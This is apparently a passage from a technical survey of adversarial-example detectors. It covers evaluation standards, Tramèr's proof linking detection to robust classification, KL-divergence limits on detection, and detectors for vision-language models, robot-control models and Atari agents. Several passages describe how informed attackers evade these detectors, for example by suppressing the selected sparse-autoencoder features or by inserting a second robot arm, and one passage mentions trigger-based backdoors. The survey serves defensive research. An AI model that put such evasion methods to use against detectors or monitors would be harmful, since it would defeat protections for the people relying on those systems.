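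GraphRectify's inventors again ran the informed attacks themselves. They used four kinds of attack, all with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, on three datasets and three changes of architecture. Averaged over all conditions, GraphRectify had a higher area under the ROC curve than a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Its advantage was largest when the original and new classifiers were different types of network and when there was enough data to adapt the detector. With very little data, training from scratch was competitive.

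This is evidence that knowledge of how to detect attacks can transfer between networks. It is weaker evidence of security, since a detector can beat its rivals on average and still miss most informed attacks. GraphRectify learns only from attacks on the classifier, and in both RADAR and *Learning to Verify*, detectors trained that way failed against informed attackers. GraphRectify's software also blocks gradients from flowing back through the old classifier, which makes sense in training. If the test attacks kept that block, they would miss one of the two routes by which the image affects the score, and so underestimate what an attacker could do.

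For RADAR, the signature-guided verifier and GraphRectify alike, the evidence consists of the designers' own attacks, with no outside confirmation in the papers.

### What a convincing evaluation reports

Evaluators should attack the classifier and the detector together, and describe the failed attempts as well as the most successful one. Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Readers can judge whether an attack suited the detector only if the paper gives the attack's objective and describes what the testers changed when it stalled.

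Evaluations should state the perturbation budget, the distance measure and the attacker's goal. Results for Dense Layer Analysis differed between budgets of 0.01 and 0.031, and the verifier's results depended on whether distance was measured in L-infinity or L2. A curve of the attack's success rate against the budget is better than a single number. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and it should approach 100% once the budget is large enough to turn one image into another. If it levels off well before that, the cause is probably a flaw in the attack.

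Results for several attacks are easy to misread when a paper lists them separately or averages them. Two attacks that each succeed on half of the images may succeed on the same half, or together they may succeed on every image. An attacker can try both, so an image should count as a successful attack if any attack works on it, with the detection threshold fixed beforehand on ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner's 1% false positive rate is a stricter standard than the 5% that most later studies use. On CIFAR-10, the verifier caught 39% of attacks at 5% but only 22% at 1%.

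The comparison also needs a strong baseline. The principal-component defence compared well with a weak network but poorly with an ordinary one. A detector that protects less than adversarial training is hard to justify unless it preserves more accuracy or takes less compute. Carlini and Wagner advise against relying on MNIST alone.

Finally, other people have to be able to attack the system. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors in their 2017 study because they could not get the code, even when they asked for it. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defences was public or available on request, which is a large part of why outsiders could break them so quickly.

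## Mathematical limits on detection

Defeating one detector doesn't show that a better one would fail. After defeating ten, Carlini and Wagner could conclude only that there was no known intrinsic property separating adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. A proof can cover detectors that nobody has built. Tramèr proved that anyone with a robust detector can, in principle, build a robust classifier, so detecting small alterations can't be much easier than classifying the altered images correctly. An older statistical bound, which covers alterations of any size, limits how well any rule can tell attacked observations from ordinary ones when the two have similar distributions.

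### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. A classifier that can't reject images must label all of these versions correctly. Tramèr showed that, ignoring running time, building such a classifier to be robust at $\epsilon/2$ is no harder than building a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$.

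Suppose that $f$ is a detector of this kind, robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, and that an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts it, return the label that $f$ gives.
2. If $f$ refuses, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any that $f$ accepts, and return the label of that image.
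3. If there is no such image, guess.

The search can't come up empty, because the original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it. It may of course find some other image $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x, x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $x'$ is still within the distance at which $f$ is robust. Since $f$ accepted $x'$, its label must be right. The same argument covers step 1, and the new classifier is therefore correct on every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. A detector that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 yields a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't fall either, because the classifier copies $f$ whenever $f$ accepts.

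Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver expects 000 or 111 and can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The construction uses the finished detector unchanged and needs no new training data, so it preserves sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error rate. Running time increases, however, because the construction has to search for nearby images that the detector accepts. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine grey levels, giving up to about $10^{2931}$ candidates. A gradient search would be quicker, but with a neural network it may miss the accepted images.

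As a result, some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For certain tasks, earlier work proved that any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have a robust error of at least $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, however much computation it uses. A detector with the same ordinary accuracy must have an error of at least $\beta$ at distance $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr prints $\epsilon/2$ here, but the theorem gives $2\epsilon$.) Proofs that rule out only *fast* robust classifiers don't extend to detectors, because the classifier constructed from the detector is slow.

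### The way back, and what it costs

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector refuses an input $\hat{x}$ whenever some image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose an original image $x$ is altered by at most $\epsilon$ to produce $\hat{x}$, and the detector accepts $\hat{x}$ with a wrong label. Then every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ gets that wrong label, including the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, which contradicts the classifier's robustness on $x$.

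Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof relies on an image halfway between two others. Such an image always exists under L2 and L-infinity distances. It may not exist if distance is the number of changed pixels. For example, if the budget is one pixel and two images differ in one pixel, no image is half a pixel from both.

The detector's accuracy on unaltered images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy, because it rejects every unaltered image that lies too close to a border between classes. The margin detector of Laidlaw and Feizi has the same drawback. With a classifier that gets 93.68% of unaltered images right and 73.71% under attack at 8/255, the resulting detector would work up to 16/255, but it would reject about 20% of all unaltered images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

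Certified defences, whose robustness comes with a mathematical proof, fit the factor of two closely. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. The match is suggestive but doesn't test the theorem, because extra computation can help to *prove* robustness, for instance by checking every image within the budget.

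### Fourteen published detectors

The slow classifier is useful as a check on claims about detection. Tramèr took 14 detectors from the literature and, where the designers hadn't reported robust accuracy directly, computed a lower bound on it:

$$1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{classifier error}).$$

One detector, published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021, flagged at most 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. It was used with a classifier that had 5% error. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves 56%, so the theorem implies that there is a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.0. The true figure could be higher, because the subtraction counts an ordinary image twice if it is both misclassified and flagged. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust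 accuracy at that distance.

The table gives the same comparison for the detectors that earlier sections described.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Implied classifier accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
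| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier beat the best real one. The exceptions were the noise test and a detector by Jha and colleagues. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far better than the state of the art. That is fair for most of the 12, but it overstates the lead for Feinman and colleagues' detector, and even more for one by Yu and colleagues, whose implied classifier scored 7% on ImageNet against 5% for the best real one.

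Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as if they held against every attack. Few of the designers would have claimed this explicitly, but a detector provides security only if its detection rate holds against attacks that nobody has tried yet. A detector that met this standard would imply an unannounced breakthrough in classification. The other explanation for the reported rates is that stronger attacks would evade the detectors, as they later did for several of the twelve.

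A detector can also pass the check and still be weak. The noise test passed, but Tramèr and colleagues' attack defeated it.

How suspicious a failed check is depends on whether unlimited computation at test time could make a classifier much more robust. Tramèr doubts that it could but leaves the question open. Earlier work had proved that, for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in extending robustness to new images. However, for some contrived distributions, only slow classifiers can be robust.

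### The same check in 2026

The comparison gets easier for detectors as classifiers improve, but classifiers have improved slowly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by their best known robust accuracy. This figure usually comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but the leaderboard uses a lower one if a stronger attack has produced it. In April 2026, the top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a 2024 model with 73.71%, compared with 66.56% for the best model from 2021. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the 2024 model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a different model as the most robust, with 75.28%, but RobustBench shows that a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%.

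The top model learned from 300 million synthetic images as well as real ones. Generating synthetic images takes computation but no new photographs, so more computation does seem to improve robustness somewhat. The gain in this case was about seven points, and the extra computation took place during training, whereas the constructed classifier does its computation at test time.

Robust accuracy can't rise as the allowed perturbation grows, so no classifier on the list can match the 81% that Lee and colleagues' detector implies at 10/255. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, more than any listed robust model achieves on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy that Bunzel reports is 62.12% at 4/255, well below the 76% that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies at 5/255.

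One of the implied results would probably no longer be a breakthrough. Ma and Liu's detector also implied 68% accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, against 55% in Tramèr's comparison. The current best model classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly and 62.12% at 4/255, so its accuracy at 1/255 lies between the two and could well exceed 68%.

The check also applies to the newer detectors in the previous section. Attacks on RADAR at 16/255 succeeded at most 6% of the time, with 5% false positives. Even if its CIFAR-10 classifier had been wrong on 10% of ordinary images, which would be poor for an undefended network, the theorem would give a classifier with at least 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. That is five points above the top leaderboard result, which adds to the suspicion that the attacks used to test RADAR were too weak. The check gives no such reason to doubt Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier.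 Its results at 8/255 imply about 31% robust accuracy at 4/255, where classifiers had already reached 79% in 2021.

### Where the reduction stops

The theorem assumes that every image within the attacker's budget has the same correct label. Without a budget, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with an ordinary picture of a dog. A system that labels this picture a dog counts as fooled, and one that rejects it will also reject other ordinary pictures of dogs. No useful system can be robust to this attack, so the theorem is still true but applies to no useful detector. A large budget causes the same problem. Raghuram and colleagues claimed that their detector was robust on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9, which Tramèr points out is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

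Adversarial patches, which may change a small region completely, violate the triangle inequality. In a 32 by 32 image, altering a 5 by 5 patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner changes 25 pixels each time, but a single square patch that covers both must span all 1,024. The search in the proof could then find an accepted image that is a small patch away from $\hat{x}$ but not from $x$, and its label could be wrong.

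Goldwasser and colleagues obtained guarantees against arbitrary changes, for certain problems, by letting the learner see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs and refuse some of them. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested that method on CIFAR-10 and measured 14.5% robust accuracy at a setting where it effectively never refused. Their own system is designed for bounded changes and built using Tramèr's converse. It retrains on each batch, then refuses any input whose distance from a border between classes is within a quarter of the attack budget.

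Palumbo and colleagues' defense reached 73.9% at 8/255 against an attack they designed for it, compared with 44.8% for ordinary adversarial training on the same small network. They note that this is below 79%, the figure for the best classifier at half the distance, 4/255. This comparison is only a rough check for a system that retrains on every batch, because the theorem is about a fixed detector. It is also unclear how much refusing contributes on its own, because the paper gives both 63.4% and 45.8% for adversarial training with refusals, apparently under the same attack.

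Agents depart further from the theorem's assumptions. They often have more than one right action. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on either side. The theorem also averages errors over a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas an agent that errs early in an episode reaches states it would never otherwise have seen. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) add in *Illusory Attacks* that large alterations to an agent's inputs are realistic, for example through patches in front of a sensor. Their attacker chooses each alteration using everything the agent has seen and done so far.

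The theorem still applies to individual frames drawn from a fixed set if the agent has a few distinct actions, the budget is small and everyone agrees on the right action in each frame. It then limits a single-observation detector as it would for images, but not a detector that checks whether successive frames are consistent with each other.

### A bound that needs no distance

Hypothesis testing supplies a limit that holds for large alterations and long episodes too. Let $P$ be the distribution of what the detector sees without an attack, and $Q$ the distribution under attack. Each "observation" can be one frame or a whole trajectory. Write $a$ for the false alarm rate and $b$ for the miss rate, the share of attacks that the detector fails to flag. For every possible detector,

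$$d(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{1-b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{b} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_o P(o)\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$. Franzmeyer and colleagues take the inequality from earlier textbooks and build their attacks around it.

It follows from a simple fact about grouping. For any group $G$ of observations,

$$\sum_{o\in G} P(o)\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)} \;\ge\; P(G)\ln\frac{P(G)}{Q(G)},$$

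so lumping observations together can only hide differences between $P$ and $Q$. A detector sorts everything it sees into two groups, flagged and accepted. The flagged group has probability $a$ under $P$ and $1-b$ under $Q$, and the accepted group has $1-a$ and $b$. Adding the inequality for the two groups gives the bound.

Suppose that one observation has a KL divergence of 0.1. For independent observations the divergences add up, so ten of them have 1.0. Solving $d(a,b) = \mathrm{KL}$ for $b$ gives the largest share of attacks that any detector could catch:

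| Independent observations | KL divergence | Ceiling at 5% false alarms | Ceiling at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 21% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 71% | 65% |
| 30 | 3.0 | 97% | 95% |

In the rows for 10 and 30 observations, the detector gives one verdict on the whole set, and the false alarm rate is per set.

Real detectors may perform well below these limits. For example, if each observation is a number that follows a bell curve, and the attack shifts the curve by 0.447 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 0.1. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best possible detector then catches 12% of attacks after one observation and 41% after ten.

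If the KL divergence is zero, then $d(a,b)$ must be zero, which happens only when $a = 1-b$. The detector then flags attacks exactly as often as it flags ordinary data, whatever its threshold. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates equal one half in this case, but other values are possible. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm has $a=0$ and $b=1$, and does no better or worse than guessing by coin flip.

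A large divergence makes good detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. The best rule for a given false alarm rate compares how likely the observation is under $P$ and under $Q$, but the defender seldom knows $Q$ because the attacker chooses it. For example, if an attack always greyed the black border of MNIST digits, $P$ and $Q$ wouldn't overlap and the divergence would be infinite. A detector that checked the border could then be perfect, but a defender who didn't know about the attack might not check it.

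### What the order of observations can reveal

A detector that sees a whole trajectory can always imitate one that sees a single observation, by ignoring the rest. The best sequence detector therefore can't be worse than the best single-observation detector. The grouping inequality gives the same result in terms of divergence, since judging a trajectory by one of its observations lumps together all the trajectories that share it. For a trajectory of $T$ observations, the total divergence is

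$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(o_t \mid o_{<t})\,\|\,Q(o_t \mid o_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $o_{<t}$ stands for everything observed before step $t$. A single-observation detector sees how common $o_t$ is overall, but not how surprising it is after $o_{<t}$.

In a hypothetical example, a system alternates between 0 and 1, starting at either with equal probability. An attacker replaces the readings with fair coin flips. Any single reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with or without the attack. The divergence between the normal and attacked distributions of a single reading is therefore zero, so no single-observation detector can beat chance.

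A sequence detector only has to flag any reading that repeats the one before it. Ordinary sequences always alternate, so there are no false alarms. Over eleven readings, which contain ten transitions, the attack's coin flips alternate perfectly with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, so the detector catches the attack with probability $1 - 1/1024$, or about 99.9%.

No rule without false alarms could do better. Each of the two ordinary sequences has probability $1/2$ without the attack and $1/2^{11}$ under it, so the divergence is $10\ln 2 \approx 6.9$. With $a=0$, the bound becomes $\ln(1/b) \le 10\ln 2$, so $b$ is at least $1/1024$.

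Some of this gain comes from having eleven readings, and the rest comes from using their order. An ordinary sequence contains five or six ones, while coin flips give some other number about 55% of the time. A test that ignored the order could therefore catch about 55% of attacks with no false alarms.

Dependence between observations can also make a long record less informative. Ten identical frames from a frozen camera carry no more information than one. If one frame has a divergence of 0.1, the ceiling on the detection rate at 5% false alarms stays at 21%, whereas ten independent frames would raise it to 71%. Neighbouring video frames are rarely independent, so multiplying the per-frame divergence by the number of frames can overestimate or underestimate the total.

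These results apply to the best possible detectors. A trained sequence detector has to learn the normal transitions from a limited number of episodes, and only experiments, covered in a later section, can show how much it gains in practice. A cleverer attacker can also take the order of the readings into account. If the attacker in the example swapped every 0 and 1, each reading would be wrong, but the sequence would still alternate from a random start, so the divergence would be zero.

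## Single-image detection for vision-language models

Vision-language models, which link images with text, have no fixed list of classes, but many of the detectors described so far, including kernel density and the Mahalanobis score, need one.

CLIP, the best-known vision-language model, has an image encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder that does the same for text. Training makes the embeddings of matching images and captions similar. To classify a picture, a user writes prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a ship", and CLIP picks the prompt whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Another user can write different prompts or use the same image encoder to search a photo library. Other vision-language models pass the image's features to a language model, which answers in free text.

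An attack that moves the image embedding can cause errors in every task that uses the encoder. A detector that examines the embedding could protect all of these tasks, but it has to work without class labels. Users also send many kinds of images, from holiday photographs to X-rays, so a false positive rate measured on one kind may not hold for another.

### How three detectors compute their scores

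*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which looks for internal features that attacks switch on. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's inner activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the few that are not. Because only a few can be active at once, single features often correspond to recognisable patterns. SAEgis has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active for each image token, the model's representation of one small region of the picture. Its designers trained it on 500,000 samples and left the protected model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, unchanged. Detection then takes four steps:

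1. Run 800 ordinary and 100 adversarial images through the model. For each feature $i$ and image $x$, compute $\max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log(1+n_i(x))$, where $a_{i,t}$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ and $n_i$ is the number of tokens at which it is active.
2. Subtract the average for ordinary images from the average for adversarial ones, and keep the 256 features with the largest difference.
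3. For a new image, count how many of the 256 are active per token, on average. This is the detection score.
4. Flag the image if the count exceeds the 98th percentile for 100 other ordinary images, which aims at a false positive rate of 2%.

The full version averages the count over three layers, two in the image encoder and one where image features enter the language model.

The designers say SAEgis works because the autoencoder learns the patterns of ordinary images, and attacked images deviate from them. If that were the whole explanation, the autoencoder should reconstruct attacked images worse than ordinary ones, but the designers found that the reconstruction error hardly differed. SAEgis is therefore not a density score, and it needs the 100 attacked images in step 1 to learn which features matter.

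The second detector uses text prompts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They condense the 70 similarities $s_i$ into 43 numbers, 28 of which are simple statistics for the seven groups. Others measure whether related prompts respond alike. With $A_{ij}$ positive for prompts whose text embeddings are close and zero otherwise,

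$$E(x) = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(s_i(x)-s_j(x))^2$$

is large when an image matches one prompt well and its near-synonym badly. A further group of numbers records how much the responses change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A small neural network, trained on ordinary and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into a detection score. The checks with altered copies help the most, but they raise the processing time to 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a simple confidence score.

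*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the older distance scores to embeddings. It compares an image with a random batch of 64 or 128 clean reference images. One version averages the distances to the ten nearest neighbours. Another computes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at several layers and combines the values using a classifier trained on attacks. GeoDetect is not strictly a single-input method, because its score also depends on the reference batch. But the batch contains stored images rather than earlier or later inputs, so GeoDetect, like the other two detectors, ignores the order of inputs.

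Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, because CLIP-style embeddings vary mostly in a few directions, attacks push them off the surface on which ordinary embeddings lie. An attacked embedding should then be farther, on average, from a random ordinary embedding than two ordinary embeddings are from each other. But being off the surface does not guarantee this. For example, the centre of a circle of radius 1 is at distance 1 from every point on the circle, while two random points on the circle are 1.27 apart on average. The derivation also assumes that the attacker tries to get as far as possible from the ordinary distribution, whereas a real attacker only wants a wrong answer, and an informed one would try to stay close to that distribution.

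### False positive rates

The SAEgis paper reports precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the true positive rate. Each test set has 100 ordinary and 100 attacked images, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from these two figures. For example, a precision of 81.9% with every attack caught means 22 false alarms. The table compares the three detectors by the same measures, using the three-layer version of SAEgis.

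| Detector | Test | False positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis | Same data and attack as in feature selection | 0–5% | 91–100% |
| SAEgis | Different data | 1–22% | 90–100% |
| SAEgis | Different attack | 0–2% | 90–99% |
| Response profiles | CIFAR-10, PGD | 5% | 93% |
| GeoDetect, neighbours | ImageNet, CLIP | 0.9–1.6% | 95% |
| GeoDetect, neighbours | ImageNet, ALBEF | 7–94% | 95% |
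| GeoDetect, LID | ImageNet, CLIP | 1.6–1.9% | 95% |
| GeoDetect, LID | ImageNet, ALBEF | 20–68% | 95% |

GeoDetect's rates are the most favourable to the detector because they use the threshold that catches 95% of the tested attack's images, whereas SAEgis sets its threshold using only ordinary images.

However, a threshold based on 100 images depends on the two or three highest scores among them. Even if new images come from the same source, chance alone could put the true false positive rate between about 0.6% and 7%. The 5% that SAEgis reached on familiar medical images falls within this range, but the 22% on unfamiliar ones does not.

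These differences affect the main comparison, between SAEgis and PIP, an earlier detector that asks the model irrelevant questions and examines which parts of the image the model attends to. On unfamiliar data, SAEgis averaged an F1 score of 94.4%, against 79.4% for PIP, but it also flagged nearly 8% of ordinary images on average, against 2% for PIP. PIP flagged exactly two ordinary images out of 100 in all 27 of its tests, which is so regular that its threshold may have been set on the test images. SAEgis still looks better, because it caught more attacks than PIP in all five tests on unfamiliar data where it flagged at most 2% of ordinary images.

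Vashagh and Razavi-Far mostly report the area under the ROC curve for response profiles. In the one test with a stated false positive rate, the area is 98.7%, and they measured 93% detection at 5% false positives. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs followed bell curves of equal width, that area would give the same 93%, and about 86% detection at 2% false positives.

With CLIP, every version of GeoDetect separated attacked from ordinary CIFAR-10 images perfectly. This result needs some caution, and ImageNet is a better test, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and CLIP enlarges them before processing. If the attack altered the enlarged images, it could have added fine detail that no ordinary enlarged image has, much as attacks on MNIST can add grey pixels to the black border.

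### Unfamiliar data and unseen attacks

SAEgis performed worst when its designers selected features and set the threshold on medical images, then tested it on everyday photographs. The false positive rate was between 10% and 22% for the two newer of the three attacks tested. When they selected features and set the threshold on one set of photographs and tested on medical images, the rate was only 1%, but they had used that pair of datasets to choose the layers and the number of features. When they used the other set of photographs instead, the rate was 13% for one of the three attacks.

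The three attacks are SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Each crafts its alteration on other models and relies on it to fool the target as well, so the attacker needs no access to the target. When SAEgis selected its features with SSA-CWA, it caught 90% to 99% of images from the other two attacks. It caught only 28% to 58% when it used just the layer between the image encoder and the language model, but 83% to 98% with just the first layer of the image encoder, which responds to fine texture. M-Attack and FOA-Attack are so alike that they activate almost the same features in that first layer, so testing on both is little more than testing on one unseen attack.

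A simpler detector, which compares the raw activations with the averages for ordinary and attacked images at the same three layers, did about as well on unseen attacks. It did far worse on unfamiliar data, where it flagged at least 95% of ordinary photographs in two tests. Sparse features therefore seem to help mainly with new kinds of images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, using three datasets and three image encoders. The area under the curve ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%. Like PGD, MI-FGSM is iterative, though it adds momentum, and AutoAttack includes refined versions of PGD, so success on these two is weaker evidence that the detector generalizes. The Carlini-Wagner attack and Flow, which bends the image instead of changing pixel values directly, are harder tests. Flow produced the lowest area, 90.1%. Under the bell-curve assumption,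 that means catching about 41% of attacks at a 2% false positive rate.

Each response-profile detector was trained and tested on the same dataset, so these experiments did not test whether the detectors share SAEgis's weakness on unfamiliar pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a plain confidence score, the maximum softmax probability, had a larger area than the response-profile detector in 6 of 15 comparisons, even though the detector had trained on the attack it faced. On STL-10 the confidence score did much worse, with areas as low as 58%.

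GeoDetect's neighbour distance is not trained on attacks, so its results on any attack show how well it generalizes. It works well for CLIP, which keeps image and text embeddings separate. ALBEF and TCL, two other vision-language models, have a third network that fuses the embeddings, and an attacker can target its output. Against that attack on ALBEF, the neighbour distance had to flag 94% of ordinary ImageNet images to catch 95% of attacked ones. On TCL, with the captioned photographs of Flickr30k, its area under the ROC curve was 33%, so attacked images usually lay closer to the reference batch than ordinary ones did, contrary to the theory. LID's area was 85%, but it was trained on the attack.

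### Attackers who know about the detector

The SAEgis paper reports no test against an attacker who knows how the detector works. The detector's count of active features would mask gradients, but an attacker could get around this by directly lowering the activations of the 256 features.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far did attack their own detector, and its average area under the curve fell to 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10. Four distance-based scores under similar attacks had areas between 65% and 75%. An area of 79% corresponds to catching roughly 31% of attacks at 5% false positives, again assuming the scores follow bell curves. They don't report the attack's objective or the share of altered images that still fooled the model, so it is hard to tell whether a better attack would lower these figures further.

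Hasanebrahimi and colleagues gave the attacker the detector's score but a different reference batch. On Flickr30k, this reduced the area for neighbour distance from nearly 100% to between 60% and 68% with CLIP, and from 96% or more to about 51% with ALBEF and TCL when the attack targeted the image embedding. The area for LID ranged from 32% to 92% on the same dataset. The areas near or below 50% are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that GeoDetect still reliably separates attacked from ordinary images.

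The higher LID figures are also doubtful. In 5 of 20 comparisons, LID detected the informed attack better than the unaware one. This suggests that the informed attack's search missed more effective alterations in those cases, though the difference may instead come from a change in test settings, since the informed tests for ALBEF and TCL used reference batches of 32 images instead of 64.

### Models that control robots

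A vision-language-action model takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. Most attacks on these models use a patch, a visible pattern that covers a small part of the scene but can have any colours.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) tested five image-only detectors on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, in the LIBERO simulator. The best was Deep kNN, which uses a nearest-neighbour distance like GeoDetect's. Its average area under the curve was between 94% and 99% for seven patch attacks on OpenVLA, and nearly 100% for three on π0. It dropped to 78% and 71% when the attacker inserted a second robot arm into the picture. Three of the other detectors did no better than guessing. An extra arm looks natural, and density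 scores miss altered inputs that are still typical.

Their own detector compares the image with the joint positions. It works on single frames:

1. From the joint positions and the camera's known location, calculate which parts of the image should show the arm.
2. Compare each image token with typical features of the robot and of the background, using two Mahalanobis distances, to find where the model's features place the arm.
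3. Flag the frame if the two locations are too far apart.

This raised the area for the extra arm to 97% on OpenVLA and 95% on π0. For patches on π0, Deep kNN remained slightly better, so the joint positions help mainly when the image looks normal. Wang and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary images with random-noise patches added, without using attacks. The detector caught 98% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 94% on π0, with false positive rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. At 1.7%, an unattacked episode of 300 frames would have about five false alarms.

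With a real robot arm, the detector flagged all 20 attacked trials, and masking the suspicious region after detection raised the number of completed tasks from 5 to 16. In a test with one attack on OpenVLA, an attacker who knew about the detector and suppressed its score produced a patch hardly more harmful than random noise. This is encouraging, but the attacker only added the score to the attack objective, and tests of this kind have often overstated the strength of other detectors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that changes how the model sees an object, but not the arm, would avoid the detector altogether.

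A detector can also work well without helping the robot much. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the inner activations of the model π0.5. When adversarial patches appeared for short intervals, the classifier caught 82% to 85% of attacked frames with a false positive rate below 1%. Whenever it raised an alarm, the system weakened one sparse-autoencoder feature that tracked the patch. With ten intervals per episode, this raised task success only from 26% to 32%, compared with 54% without an attack. When the patch stayed in view throughout, the intervention lowered success from 12% to 9%, and even perfect detection would not have helped.

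The same classifier flagged every frame with a random-noise patch, but only 6% of frames with a plain white patch and 2% with a black one. The plain patches are harmless, so missing them is not a failure. But flagging every noise patch suggests that the classifier responds partly to busy texture, so an attack with a smoother patch might evade it. Horiba and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the classifier.

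*TMT* (2026) covers a related threat, backdoors, in which someone tampers with the model during training so that it misbehaves when a trigger appears. Its detector uses the model's previous input as well as the current one, so it is not a single-observation detector. On tasks it wasn't trained on, the detector caught 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered episodes for three kinds of backdoor, and wrongly flagged 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of ordinary episodes, respectively.

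## Single-observation detectors tested on reinforcement learning agents

Most tests of detectors on reinforcement learning agents use Atari games, in which the agent sees the screen, picks a joystick action and collects points. The task resembles image classification with actions in place of classes, and attacks such as FGSM carry over almost unchanged. Judging a detector is harder than in image classification, because a frame has no correct label, a wrong action may do no harm, and the agent has to act at every step, even after an alarm.

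### Attacks that do no damage

Whether "up" is the right action in a frame of Pong depends on what the agent does next, and several actions may be equally good. Testers therefore often compare the agent's action on the altered frame with the one it would have chosen on the unaltered frame. If the two differ, the attack changed the agent's behaviour, but the change may not matter. For example, when the ball is at the far side of the screen, the paddle has time to move the wrong way and come back.

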